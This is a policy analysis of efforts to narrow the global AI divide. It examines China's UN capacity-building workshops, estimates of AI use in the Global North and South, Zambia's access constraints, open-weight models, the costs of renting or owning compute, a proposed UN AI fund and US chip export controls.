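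The next workshop opened at Tsinghua University in Beijing on 12 May 2025, with officials and experts from nearly 40 countries and international organisations, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. China's Foreign Ministry hosted it, according to *AI capacity building workshop kicks off in Beijing* (Sun Ye, 2025), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN. Milambo spoke as co-chair of the group and acknowledged China's leadership in AI capacity-building for the Global South. The group therefore had a visible part in the workshop, but may not have helped plan it.

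News coverage of these two workshops was mostly about the speeches, but the teaching at the October 2025 workshop in Shanghai was covered in more detail. *AI for all* (Bi, 2025), also written for CGTN, describes what appears to have been one day of that workshop, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Officials from Zambia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Egypt, Brazil, Kazakhstan and other countries attended study sessions and panel discussions, made site visits, and learned how China uses AI in health care, education and environmental protection.

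Chinese technology companies also presented their products and talked with the participants about their countries' needs. Song Haitao, the institute's director, encouraged the participants to take part in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China was planning to set up in Shanghai. Song spoke at the UN meeting the following May.

As Bi described it, the workshop was closer to a study tour for officials than to technical training. A health official could learn a lot by seeing a diagnostic tool at work in a clinic and asking the people who run it what goes wrong, but would be learning about Chinese systems from Chinese suppliers, with little chance to compare them with others. A few days of talks and visits would not teach an engineer to adapt a model to a new language.

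The figure of nearly 200 is hard to reconcile with what Fu had said a year earlier. On 6 May 2025, Fu told the group that two seminars in Beijing and Shanghai had already drawn over 180 participants from more than 40 countries. If those were the first two workshops in the series, the October one would have added fewer than 20 people. The dates don't fit either, because the Tsinghua workshop opened six days after Fu spoke.

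Fu may have included people who had registered for Tsinghua, or may have meant a different seminar in Beijing. The figures in the two speeches may also cover different groups, since "participants" can include Chinese experts and staff of international organisations, while "representatives from member states" should not. These explanations can't be told apart without attendance lists.

If the figure of nearly 200 is right, each workshop had about 65 foreign representatives on average, or fewer than two per country at a workshop with nearly 40 countries. A government could send one person from its foreign ministry and one from its technology ministry, but probably couldn't also send someone from its health ministry the same year.

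Fu also shifted credit for the seminars from China to the group. In 2025 he cited them as an example of how China "leads" with actions as well as initiatives, but in 2026 he said "our Group" had organised them. The earlier version fits the evidence better, because the Chinese government hosted all of them, one jointly with the UN, and the first took place before the group existed.

### The Hangzhou workshop

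The workshop that Fu announced on 5 May 2026 began on 25 May at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) helped run it. The department advises governments on development policy and on putting public services online.

Its head, Li Junhua, opened the workshop with a video message, which the United Nations published. Citing a 2024 UN survey, Li said that very few countries had rules for the ethical and responsible use of AI in public administration. Li said countries needed national AI strategies, better control of data, capable public institutions and technical skills. Li was also concerned that small businesses in many countries have trouble using AI to innovate and create jobs. Over several days, participants were to exchange ideas with people from government, universities, innovation centres and companies.

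This programme was closer to what the health ministry needs from its regulators and lawmakers than a tour of Chinese applications would have been, and UN DESA can draw on the experience of many governments. However, Li's message describes what the workshop was meant to do and gives no attendance figure.

The group's role is unclear here too. Fu had said the group would host the workshop with UN DESA. Li thanked the Chinese hosts and "all our partners", but did not mention the group or Zambia. The group may have helped to recruit participants or shape the agenda without being thanked by name. But the known hosts and supporters were a UN department and Chinese institutions, which could have held the same workshop without the group.

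### China's own training courses

China also runs AI courses for foreigners that have no evident connection with the group. The World Internet Conference (2026), an organisation based in China, mentioned local training and joint education programmes with partner countries, and said that China had launched further AI capacity-building activities since the start of 2026. In July 2026 Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, according to Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). That averages 1,000 places a year, five times the total Fu claimed for the three workshops.

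The numbered workshops now belong to this larger programme. The fourth took place at Peking University from 7 to 12 September 2026, and Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, presented it as a prompt start on Xi's pledge (万 and 邵, 2026, *外交部：愿同各方共同努力，让人工智能产生持续价值*). The numbering shows that the ministry did not count the Hangzhou workshop as part of the series.

Representatives of more than 30 countries came to Peking University for a week of discussions and visits, according to 第一财经's *外交部部长助理刘彬出席第四期人工智能能力建设研讨班开班式* (2026). At the opening, Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, told them that capacity-building should help developing countries develop AI themselves and should not be one-sided giving. Milambo had made much the same argument in New York four months earlier.

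## How unequally is AI shared among countries?

Fu's warning that AI could become a game for rich countries may be about who uses AI. Poorer countries are well behind in use, although most of the world's users already live in them. Or the warning may be about who makes the leading models and owns the computers that run them, where the United States and China are far ahead of all other countries, rich or poor. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) has separate indices for leading models, infrastructure and use.

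### How many people use AI

Microsoft also publishes the broadest figures on use, estimating the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. That share reached 18.8 percent worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the latest results. The earlier figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the last column is calculated from them.

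| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft concludes that the divide is widening, and in percentage points it is. But the North started from a higher level, and use grew at similar rates over the whole period, by about 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South. If both keep growing at these rates, the gap in points will keep widening until the North starts to run out of new users.

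*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft makes the estimates. Microsoft starts with Windows computers whose owners share diagnostic data, leaves out people with very little recorded use, and calculates the proportion of the rest who visit ChatGPT, DeepSeek or one of 17 other AI services. It multiplies that proportion by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet. Then it adds phone users, assuming that AI use is split between phones and computers in the same way as general web use, and subtracts the people it has probably counted twice.

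The assumption about phones matters most in Africa, where many people can go online only by phone. The African data are also sparse. Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, shares a single regional estimate with 11 other West African countries. Zambia and Kenya have their own estimates, but Kenya's is hard to reconcile with other evidence.

Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, reported a survey in which 97.5 percent of Kenyan adults who were online had used an AI tool in the past month. Microsoft's figure for Kenya was 8.7 percent. The survey excluded people who were offline, but that explains only a small part of the difference, since Misra and colleagues put use among Kenyans with internet access at about 22 percent. Online surveys also tend to reach keen internet users, and this one counted anyone who had asked a chatbot a single question. Microsoft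 probably underestimates use because it infers AI use on phones from use on computers. The true rate is likely between 8.7 and 97.5 percent.

### Two in three, and 5 percent

In some high-income economies, two in three people already use AI tools, while in many low-income countries use remains close to 5 percent, according to *The Next Great Divergence*, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) web page for a report launched in December 2025. UNDP's acting representative in China repeated both figures at a forum in May 2026 (George 2026, *Opening Remarks by Mr James George at the Inaugural Forum*).

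UNDP says that 1.2 billion people use AI and that nearly 70 percent of them live in developing countries. The web page gives no source for these figures, but the most likely one is Microsoft. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* gives the same total, and its averages for the first half of 2025 imply that 69 percent of users were in the Global South.

If Microsoft is the source, UNDP rounded up to reach two in three. The highest shares in the first half of 2025 were 59.4 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 58.6 percent in Singapore, which are closer to three in five. Norway came third with 45.3 percent. At the other end, Cambodia was at 4.6 percent and Afghanistan at 5.1 percent, but most low-income African countries were between 6 and 9 percent. UNDP therefore compared two small, exceptional economies with the bottom of the table. One of its infographics also omits the word "some", which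 makes two in three the figure for high-income countries in general, although the average for the Global North was under one in four.

The upper figure has since become more accurate. RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลก* (2026), a Thai news report, puts the Emirates at 73.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. (凤凰网 gives 70.1 percent, the figure for the previous quarter.) Singapore was at 64.3 percent. The lower figure has become slightly less accurate, because even Cambodia had risen to 5.7 percent by March 2026.

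The total of 1.2 billion users doesn't match Microsoft's rate of about 15 percent, which applies to people aged 15 to 64. There are roughly 5.3 billion people in that age group, so the rate gives about 800 million users. Getting 1.2 billion requires applying the rate to the whole world population, including small children.

UNDP also surveyed people in 21 countries. Gulf News' *UN report warns AI may widen gap between rich and poor* reports that 20 percent of respondents had recently used AI for work, health or education, which is close to Microsoft's world average. This doesn't settle the figure for Zambia, but it does suggest that Microsoft's global estimate is about right. The survey also found that 66 percent expected to use AI for these purposes within a year, though that is a forecast by the respondents and not a measure of actual use.

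### Chips, models and researchers

Computing power is much more concentrated than use. ИноСМИ's *"Разрыв особенно велик": в отчете Microsoft об ИИ вскрылось неприятное* (2026), a Russian article on Microsoft's research, gives the United States and China a combined share of 86 percent, most likely of data-centre capacity. The figure can't be a share of users, because Microsoft's estimates imply that only about a quarter of the world's AI users live in the two countries.

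Data centre figures are only a rough guide to how AI is shared among countries, since many data centres mostly store files or run websites. A data centre's location also doesn't determine who controls or uses it. An American company can own a data centre in Africa and decide who may use it, and a ministry can rent computers on another continent if it has the money and a good connection. US limits on chip exports also affect which countries can buy the best hardware.

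The leading models come from the same two countries. Zhang, citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the gap between the two countries' best systems has almost closed, but this has not helped countries that make no leading models.

Talent is harder to measure. Patent counts put China and the United States far ahead, but they depend on national rules and incentives as well as on where researchers work. A Zambian engineer who moves to California, for example, will appear in American figures.

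The shortage in poorer countries also extends to basic computer skills. According to *The Next Great Divergence*, the slides for UNDP's report (Schellekens, 2025), only one in four urban residents of the Asia-Pacific region and fewer than one in five rural residents can use basic spreadsheet functions. A country in that position has few people to train as AI engineers, and its ministries will struggle to find staff who can check an AI tool's output.

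Most rich countries also use AI more than they make it. Norway ranks third in the world for AI use. The United States leads in models and infrastructure but ranks 21st for use, with 33.0 percent.

Using AI is also getting cheaper. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes much of the spread of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, to its being free, and estimates that people in Africa use it two to four times as much as people in other regions. A free chatbot does little to help a country build a leading model, which still takes large numbers of chips, a reliable power supply and experienced researchers.

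Counting users can also make the divide look smaller than it is. A student who asks a chatbot one question and a programmer who has AI agents writing code all day may each count as one user. Schellekens cites the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that new technologies have been reaching poor countries sooner, but that the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people use them has grown. AI could easily follow that pattern, since chatbots became available in much of the world within months and the most expensive uses are at companies in rich countries.

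Schellekens expects the forces driving countries apart to prevail. The forecast is reasonable, but the slides support it partly with the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index for 2023. A single year's index shows which countries were better prepared, but not whether the others have been catching up since.

### China's position

China is a developing country in UN diplomacy, and its rate of AI use resembles that of other developing countries. According to Microsoft, 16.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI in the first quarter of 2026, slightly above the Global South's average and well below the Global North's. India, Brazil and Vietnam all had higher rates.

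This estimate is probably too low. Misra and colleagues warn that Microsoft has limited data from China, and the services they track don't include Doubao, a very popular chatbot from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. For the same reason, Microsoft's estimate that DeepSeek has 89 percent of the Chinese market is hard to believe.

The estimates also conflict. Misra and colleagues found that China's rate rose from 8 to 20 percent in the months after DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025, giving it more than 195 million users, the most in the world. Microsoft's later tables put the rate at around 16 percent. Either many of those people stopped using AI or, more plausibly, the method gives unstable results for China.

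Whatever the true rate, China is clearly one of two countries that produce leading models in quantity, and it has far more computing power than any other member of the Global South. So the sentence Fu used at the UN is only half right as a description of the danger. One danger is that people in poor countries won't get to use AI, and wealth is a good predictor of use: Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between countries' ranks for income per person and for AI use, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Another is that a few countries could withhold models or computing power from the rest. China is one of those few, while Norway, which is much richer per person, is one of the countries that could be denied them.

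### How well models handle African languages

A chatbot is of limited use to people who can't speak to it in their own language. Microsoft's report for early 2026 says models have improved greatly in languages other than English, based on a test that asks a model the same knowledge questions in 14 languages. Two of them, Swahili and Yoruba, are from sub-Saharan Africa.

Microsoft gives only the average for all 14 languages, which can hide a weak result in one of them. A model that scored 90 percent in 13 of the languages and 62 percent in Yoruba would still average 88 percent. The test is also written, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can follow a patient describing chest pain aloud in a noisy clinic. It doesn't include Bemba or Nyanja, two of the most widely spoken languages in Zambia.

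AI models do seem to attract more users when they handle the local language better. OpenAI's models went from a score of 16 on South Korea's university entrance exam to a perfect 100 within a few generations, and AI use in the country rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 percent a year later. Microsoft also credits government policy and a craze for cartoon-style images for the increase. Korean is not a close parallel to Bemba, because models have a great deal of Korean text online to learn from, and South Korea is a rich market that AI companies have every reason to serve.

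The *AI Diffusion Report* finds that AI use is lower in countries where the predominant languages have little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Microsoft's example, Malawi, is a poor one because it has no estimate of its own and has the same figure as Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique. The finding is plausible, but data this coarse can't establish how much language matters in any one African country.

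### Which constraint binds first in Zambia

People need electricity, an internet connection and basic digital skills before they can use AI, and some are excluded at each step. According to Microsoft's report for early 2026, 88.9 percent of people in the Global South have electricity and 65.7 percent use the internet, compared with 98.1 and 90.1 percent in the North. If the South had the North's internet access and the newly connected used AI as much as those already online, its rate of AI use would rise from 15.4 to about 21 percent, closing roughly half of the gap with the North. Skills, language, income and the kind of work people do would have to account for the other half.

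Zambia is a more extreme case. Misra and colleagues calculated the share of people with internet access who use AI. Dividing their figure for AI use in the whole population by this one gives the share of people online. The 2026 figures come from Microsoft's later table.

| Country | Use AI, first half of 2025 | Use AI, first quarter of 2026 | Use AI among people online, 2025 | People online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
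| Zambia | 11.7% | 13.1% | 34.1% | 34% |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.7% | 21.7% | 36% |
| South Africa | 19.3% | 23.1% | 25.3% | 77% |
| China | 15.4% | 16.4% | 16.7% | 92% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 28.0% | 94% |

On these figures, Zambians who are online use AI more than Americans who are online, and about twice as much as people online in China. Zambia's overall rate is low because only about a third of its people have internet access. Among countries with their own estimates, Misra and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 15 with the lowest access. An average of 23 percent of people online in those countries used AI, against 20 percent in the others. They concluded that the main barrier is access, not a lack of demand.

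The 34 percent figure for Zambia is probably too high, because it is the rate of AI use among working-age people divided by the rate of internet access in the whole population, including children, who are less likely to be online. The same calculation gives 66 percent for Uganda, more than for Singapore, because a regional estimate of AI use is divided by a very low figure for internet access. Zambia's result is more credible than Uganda's because it uses an estimate for Zambia itself, but it is not precise.

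Zambians who are already online tend to be richer, better educated and more urban than those who aren't. English is Zambia's official language and the main language of its schools, so many of them can use a foreign chatbot that doesn't work in Bemba or Nyanja. The next people to get a connection may know less English and find AI less useful.

Even so, internet access matters more than enthusiasm for AI. If every Zambian had been online in 2025 and the newcomers had used AI only half as much as those already online, the overall rate would have been about 23 percent, equal to the average for the Global North. If access had stayed the same and Zambians online had used AI at the American rate, the overall rate would have fallen to just under 10 percent.

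Electricity is part of the access problem. Only around half of Zambians have it at home, and most of the supply is hydroelectric, so the severe drought of 2024 led to power cuts that lasted much of the day. But home electricity can't be the whole explanation, because people can charge a phone at a shop or from a small solar panel, and some households with power are still offline.

Cost may also limit AI use in Zambia. Misra and colleagues list the country's economic output as $1,331 per person a year, or about $111 a month. A $60 smartphone would cost more than half a month's output per person, and many rural families live on far less than the average. The UN's broadband commission considers basic internet service affordable if it costs no more than 2 percent of average monthly income, which in Zambia would be a little over $2. A text conversation with a chatbot uses very little data, so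 the phone and the minimum data bundle are probably bigger obstacles than AI companies' fees.

The order is different for the health ministry. It first needs power and an internet connection at its clinics, and could provide both before every household has them. Its next problem would be language, because many of the patients its nurses see cannot manage in English. Zambia's high rate of chatbot use makes this problem easy to miss, since most people already using AI can manage in English.

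## Can training, open models and shared computing narrow the gap?

The remedies that speakers offered in New York would help the health ministry get people who can build and judge AI tools, models to build on and computers to run them. In a speech that the United Nations published, Li Junhua told the Hangzhou workshop that UN members had called for such support, including training and access to open models. None of these remedies would bring clinics electricity or an internet connection, which the ministry needs first.

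### Training

A short course can be useful if it reaches the right official. Someone who writes a government's rules for buying software, for instance, influences every AI contract the government signs. China's numbered workshops are mostly for officials, so it is unfair to judge them by how many engineers they train.

The workshops are still very small. They averaged about 65 representatives, but China Daily reported only 37 at Tsinghua, from 35 developing countries. If that count and Fu's total of nearly 200 are both right, the two Shanghai workshops averaged about 80. Most of the countries at Tsinghua sent one official for six days. Xi later promised 5,000 places over five years, which would give each of roughly 130 developing countries about eight places a year. That could train a small team, provided its members kept working together.

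China's science ministry held a longer course in Shanghai from 11 to 25 April 2026, for 21 participants from 12 developing countries, including Ethiopia, Kenya and Rwanda. CGAIG (2026), an AI governance centre whose secretary-general lectured on the course, described most of the talks. The subjects included steel production, seismic exploration, business models for AI smartphones, technical standards and Chinese governance. One talk was about health care in developing countries. At least five of the 18 lecturers worked for companies, including ByteDance and the phone maker OPPO.

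The course was supposed to develop technical talent, but two weeks of lectures on such varied subjects can only give an overview. None of the talks CGAIG described covered adapting a model to local data. The reported results are also general: participants learned more about China's AI industry, and several wanted to work with Chinese institutions again. CGAIG gave no test scores and did not follow up on what anyone did after returning home.

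Germany's development agency appears to have had a much better result with a course that teaches officials to write procurement guidelines, assess the effects of algorithms and set up controlled trials of new systems. According to the United Nations Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), over 87 percent of graduates had implemented national AI strategies within 18 months.

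The report cites no source for that figure, and the figure is hard to interpret. Implementing a national strategy takes more than one person, so if five officials from one country took the course, a single strategy may be counted five times. Governments that send people on such a course may also have been writing a strategy already. In 2024, 41 percent of UN members had one. According to the same report, many countries with strategies have no clear plan for carrying them out.

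A better evaluation would test participants before the course and a year after it, and compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place. For example, an examiner could give health ministry officials a supplier's contract with several bad clauses and count how many they find.

Another objection to training is that it may end up benefiting a richer country, because engineers who can adapt AI models can usually earn far more abroad. The UN report suggests teaching at local universities, giving graduates reasons to stay, and bringing in experts from the diaspora. For engineers, this is probably a better use of money than sending them to Shanghai for training. It would take years, though, and a ministry that has to sign a contract next month needs to train its officials faster.

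### Open-weight models

China's vice-minister Chen told the May meeting that his country was pursuing an open-source approach to AI, China Daily reported. There are strong financial reasons to use someone else's model. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest training runs could cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

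Suppose the health ministry downloads a model with 8 billion parameters. If the licence allows it, the ministry can start using the model without paying the developer, and its patients' records need never leave its own computers. Engineers can store each parameter in half a byte instead of two bytes. This usually makes the model slightly less accurate but shrinks it from 16 gigabytes to 4, small enough for a good laptop.

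Adapting the model takes more memory. Ordinary training stores several extra numbers for each parameter, bringing the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for this model. Engineers often avoid this by using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on.

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers. A grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million parameters. The add-on for that grid could be two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many. The software multiplies the thin grids together to get a correction the size of the original grid, then adds it to the original. A single good graphics card can adapt the ministry's model this way.

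The hardware for one modest tool is therefore fairly cheap. The ministry will find it harder to hire qualified engineers, and harder still to collect the recordings and patient records. Low-rank adaptation also works best when the model already handles the language reasonably well. A small add-on can adapt the model to how nurses in Zambia describe symptoms, but can't easily make up for training data that contained hardly any Bemba.

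The UN's Scientific Panel warned in November 2026 that AI models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African ones. The panel sees value in countries testing AI systems in their own languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Such testing is much cheaper than building a model, and a ministry could start with a few nurses and several hundred typical questions. The tests would be useful whichever country the model came from.

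Chinese models already have a following in Africa. At the Tsinghua workshop, the Kenyan official John Nusu Nwamanzi cited DeepSeek as an example of their growing influence. Microsoft estimates that Africans use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere, which suggests that a free product can spread quickly. But Microsoft counted visits to the chatbot, which runs on DeepSeek's own servers. Its users send their questions to the company and cannot alter the model, so they gain little from its open weights.

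The most common objection to Chinese models is censorship. China requires AI services for its public to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models often repeat the government's position on Taiwan or refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Some of this behaviour comes from the parameters, so downloading a model doesn't remove it. It would hardly affect a diagnostic tool, but it would matter a lot if the education ministry built a history tutor on the same model.

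Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. Perplexity had skilled engineers and knew which subjects to look for, while a ministry might miss a bias it did not expect. Closed American models can be biased too, and customers have much less power to change them. For correcting bias, an open Chinese model is better than a closed model from any country, but only if the government using it has people who can test and retrain it.

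A developer can't take back a model that someone has already downloaded, but it can stop publishing new ones, and a government can restrict their export. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

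The health ministry could therefore keep using a published model or a Chinese chatbot. It might have difficulty getting a Chinese company to install an unpublished model on servers in Lusaka. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft restricts open models less than a general ban would, but it leaves ready-made services among the easiest things to obtain. China Daily (2026) reported that Pakistan's ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, had said in July that developing countries need more than finished products, including the data, computing capacity, models, tools and technical support to develop AI themselves. The co-chairs of the UN's Global Dialogue similarly concluded that countries must build "capacity, not access alone", according to UN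 Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

### Is compute the binding constraint?

Moses Jeres, a digital specialist at Zambia's UN mission, spoke at the same July briefing as Ahmad, which China's mission had organised. Jeres said that computing power remains the limiting factor for most African countries. He added that the obstacle was access to computing infrastructure, quality data and comparable standards, rather than ambition or talent. On that basis, he welcomed the promises on computing that China had made in Shanghai.

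For ordinary Zambians who want to use AI, the lack of an internet connection is a bigger problem than a lack of chips. Jeres's claim is more convincing for people who want to build AI. UNDP's *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power* describes the members of Zindi, an online community for African data scientists. About 95 percent of them rely on ordinary laptops or on Google Colab, a free service with usage limits. Another 4 percent can rent GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computing, but most of them can afford only about $1,000 a month. If these members are typical, most newly trained data scientists would also have to rely on laptops or Colab.

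According to the World Economic Forum, many data-centre operators report underused racks and disappointing returns, which is evidence against a simple shortage of machines. The Forum sees the constraint shifting towards uncertain demand and the high cost of GPUs. Developers can still be frustrated while equipment sits idle, because a half-empty data centre may have few AI chips or charge more than a start-up can pay.

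Africa may also need surprisingly little computing power. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, a summary of a panel discussion, puts the continent's annual need at 2.5 million GPU-hours, which about 285 GPUs running all year would supply. The figure can only be right if it covers research and small companies but not the computing behind chatbots for hundreds of millions of people. A few donors could meet all of that narrower need.

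### Donated, rented or national computing

Donated compute is the cheapest option for recipients. *Bridging the new digital divide*, from the mobile industry's trade association, GSMA, recommends donating hardware and cloud computing credits. UNDP is setting up GPU units for start-ups and universities, powered by renewable energy when it is available. UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment* predicts that these units will cut operating costs by a maximum of $600,000 a year.

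A donation can run out just as people come to depend on it. Companies may also have commercial reasons for giving. The UN's financing report suggests that they provide services at cost or below market rates in return for access to new markets and talent. That exchange is reasonable if the ministry can switch suppliers afterwards, which is easier with an open-weight model that runs on any supplier's machines.

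Renting lets the ministry pay only for what it uses. UNDP estimates that $1,000 a month buys about two hours a day on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, which works out at roughly $17 an hour. Some cloud companies have charged $2 an hour or less for the same chip, so UNDP may have assumed a bundle of chips or an expensive supplier.

Suppose the ministry needs 500 hours on one chip to adapt its model, including failed attempts, and 3,000 hours a year to answer questions from its clinics. It could instead buy a server with eight such chips for $200,000, replace it after four years, and spend $39,000 a year on electricity and technical staff. The server would cost $89,000 a year no matter how little the ministry used it. These costs are illustrative assumptions.

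| Chip-hours used in a year | Share of the server's capacity | Renting at $2 an hour | Renting at $17 an hour | Owning the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 5% | $7,000 | $59,500 | $89,000 |
| 35,000 | 50% | $70,000 | $595,000 | $89,000 |
| 70,000 | 100% | $140,000 | $1,190,000 | $89,000 |

A ministry with one tool should rent, even at $17 an hour. If it shares a server with universities, companies and other ministries, owning becomes cheaper than renting at $2 an hour once they use nearly two-thirds of the server's capacity. If renting costs $17 an hour, they need to use only about 8 percent. Whether a country should buy computers therefore depends heavily on the rental prices it can get and how many people will use the machines.

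Renting computing power carries a risk of losing access that the price does not reflect. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the network of think tanks that advises the G7, warns that a few providers can restrict or withdraw access, and that wars or natural disasters could interrupt it. The paper recommends binding access rights and contracts that guarantee continuity. Such a contract would help in a dispute with a supplier, but is unlikely to protect Zambia if the supplier's own government orders the supplier to cut off service. A small server in Lusaka that could keep the most important services running would offer better protection.

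A national data centre offers more control, as long as the country can power it and has enough users for it. Zambia already has one, built by the Chinese company Huawei. According to the MIT Kuo Sharper Center, Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but less than 2 percent of its data-centre capacity, and about 600 million Africans have no electricity. An eight-chip server with cooling needs only around 10 kilowatts, about as much as five kettles, but a large AI data centre can need thousands of times more. On the panel that Digital Watch summarised, Martin Tisné warned against "white elephant" data centres that hardly anyone uses, and favoured investing more in open-source AI and finding better ways to share data.

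For the poorest countries, the UN's financing report recommends a small amount of local compute combined with cloud services, which fits the figures in the table. Countries could also share machines, so that each sits idle less often. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that groups of countries pool their computers and expertise to depend less on the AI superpowers. In November 2026, participants at a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados proposed regional pools of GPUs, paid for by governments, businesses and philanthropies, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Members would have to agree on whose work goes first and whether one country's patient records may be stored on another's machines.

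### The proposed UN fund

The UN's financing report also proposes a Global Fund for AI, which the organisation's AI advisory body suggested in 2024. The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and concentrate on countries with almost no AI capacity. Over two to four years, it would help a group of them obtain basic skills, compute, data, models and a national strategy. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, landlocked or small island states. If they shared the money equally, each would receive between $11 million and $33 million. That could pay for several servers, a language-data project and a team of engineers, but not for a large data centre.

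Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money. The report also suggests that technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions. The report models this proposal on the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. That charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, but participating governments require airlines to collect it. Because the platforms' donations would be voluntary, each company would have a good reason not to donate and to let its competitors pay instead.

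Creditors could also cancel debt if the borrower spends an equivalent amount on AI capacity. This might appeal to Zambia, which defaulted in 2020, but it frees up money only if the country would otherwise have repaid the debt.

The fund could pay out in stages as countries reach agreed targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. But AI capacity is harder to measure than the number of people who receive treatment, and a government could meet an easy target, such as publishing a strategy, without being able to do anything new. The UN report partly addresses this problem by recommending independent evaluations and yearly reports on changes in AI capability and their effects on development.

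Progress on the fund has been slow. The United Nations' page *Objective 5.9*, which tracks its commitment to develop financing options, marks the first milestone as completed because Secretary-General Guterres submitted the report. In a speech published by the United Nations, he then announced consultations on setting up the fund. UN News (2026) reported that in February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion, which he described as less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true of the very largest companies. In July he said he would urge the General Assembly to establish the fund, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance*.

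The fund was still a proposal when Guterres spoke in Barbados on 23 November. The summit called on governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, but there is no public sign that anyone has pledged money to the fund. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

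## Why does China promote AI capacity-building, and how has the United States responded?

China's diplomats argue for AI capacity-building mainly on grounds of fairness. In May 2025, Fu promised the group that China would protect developing countries' right to develop and use AI "on an equal footing" (Zhang, 2025). Fu had told the Security Council the previous December that barriers based on ideological differences undermine that right (Zhang, 2024). By this argument, American restrictions on chip sales are unfair to the countries that want to buy chips as well as to the companies that make them.

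China also wants governments to work on AI through the UN, where every country has a seat. In Geneva in July 2026, Ambassador Jia Guide called for the UN to be the "main channel" for this work, according to *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). Chinese diplomats contrast the UN with "small circles" of countries that write rules and impose them on everyone else. This criticism is partly fair, because the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, drew up a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and no African country belongs to it. But China also uses limited groups. It belongs to BRICS, a bloc of emerging economies that has its own AI study group.

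Jia defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". The usual definition is much more demanding because it requires a state to control the data, infrastructure and expertise that its digital services depend on. A health ministry that freely chose a Chinese supplier would meet Jia's definition even if it could never afford to switch.

### American chip controls

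The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of these chips, and American export law applies to the chips even abroad. A seller in Singapore needs a US licence for a chip made in Taiwan if the buyer has its headquarters in China or in another country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries have long included Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, both neighbours of Zambia, so the controls affect some of the countries China says it is defending.

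Chinese companies could still rent the chips over the internet. A Chinese developer could, for example, train a model on thousands of chips in a Malaysian data centre. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) set out a rule intended to stop this. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees an unusually high risk that chips will be diverted.

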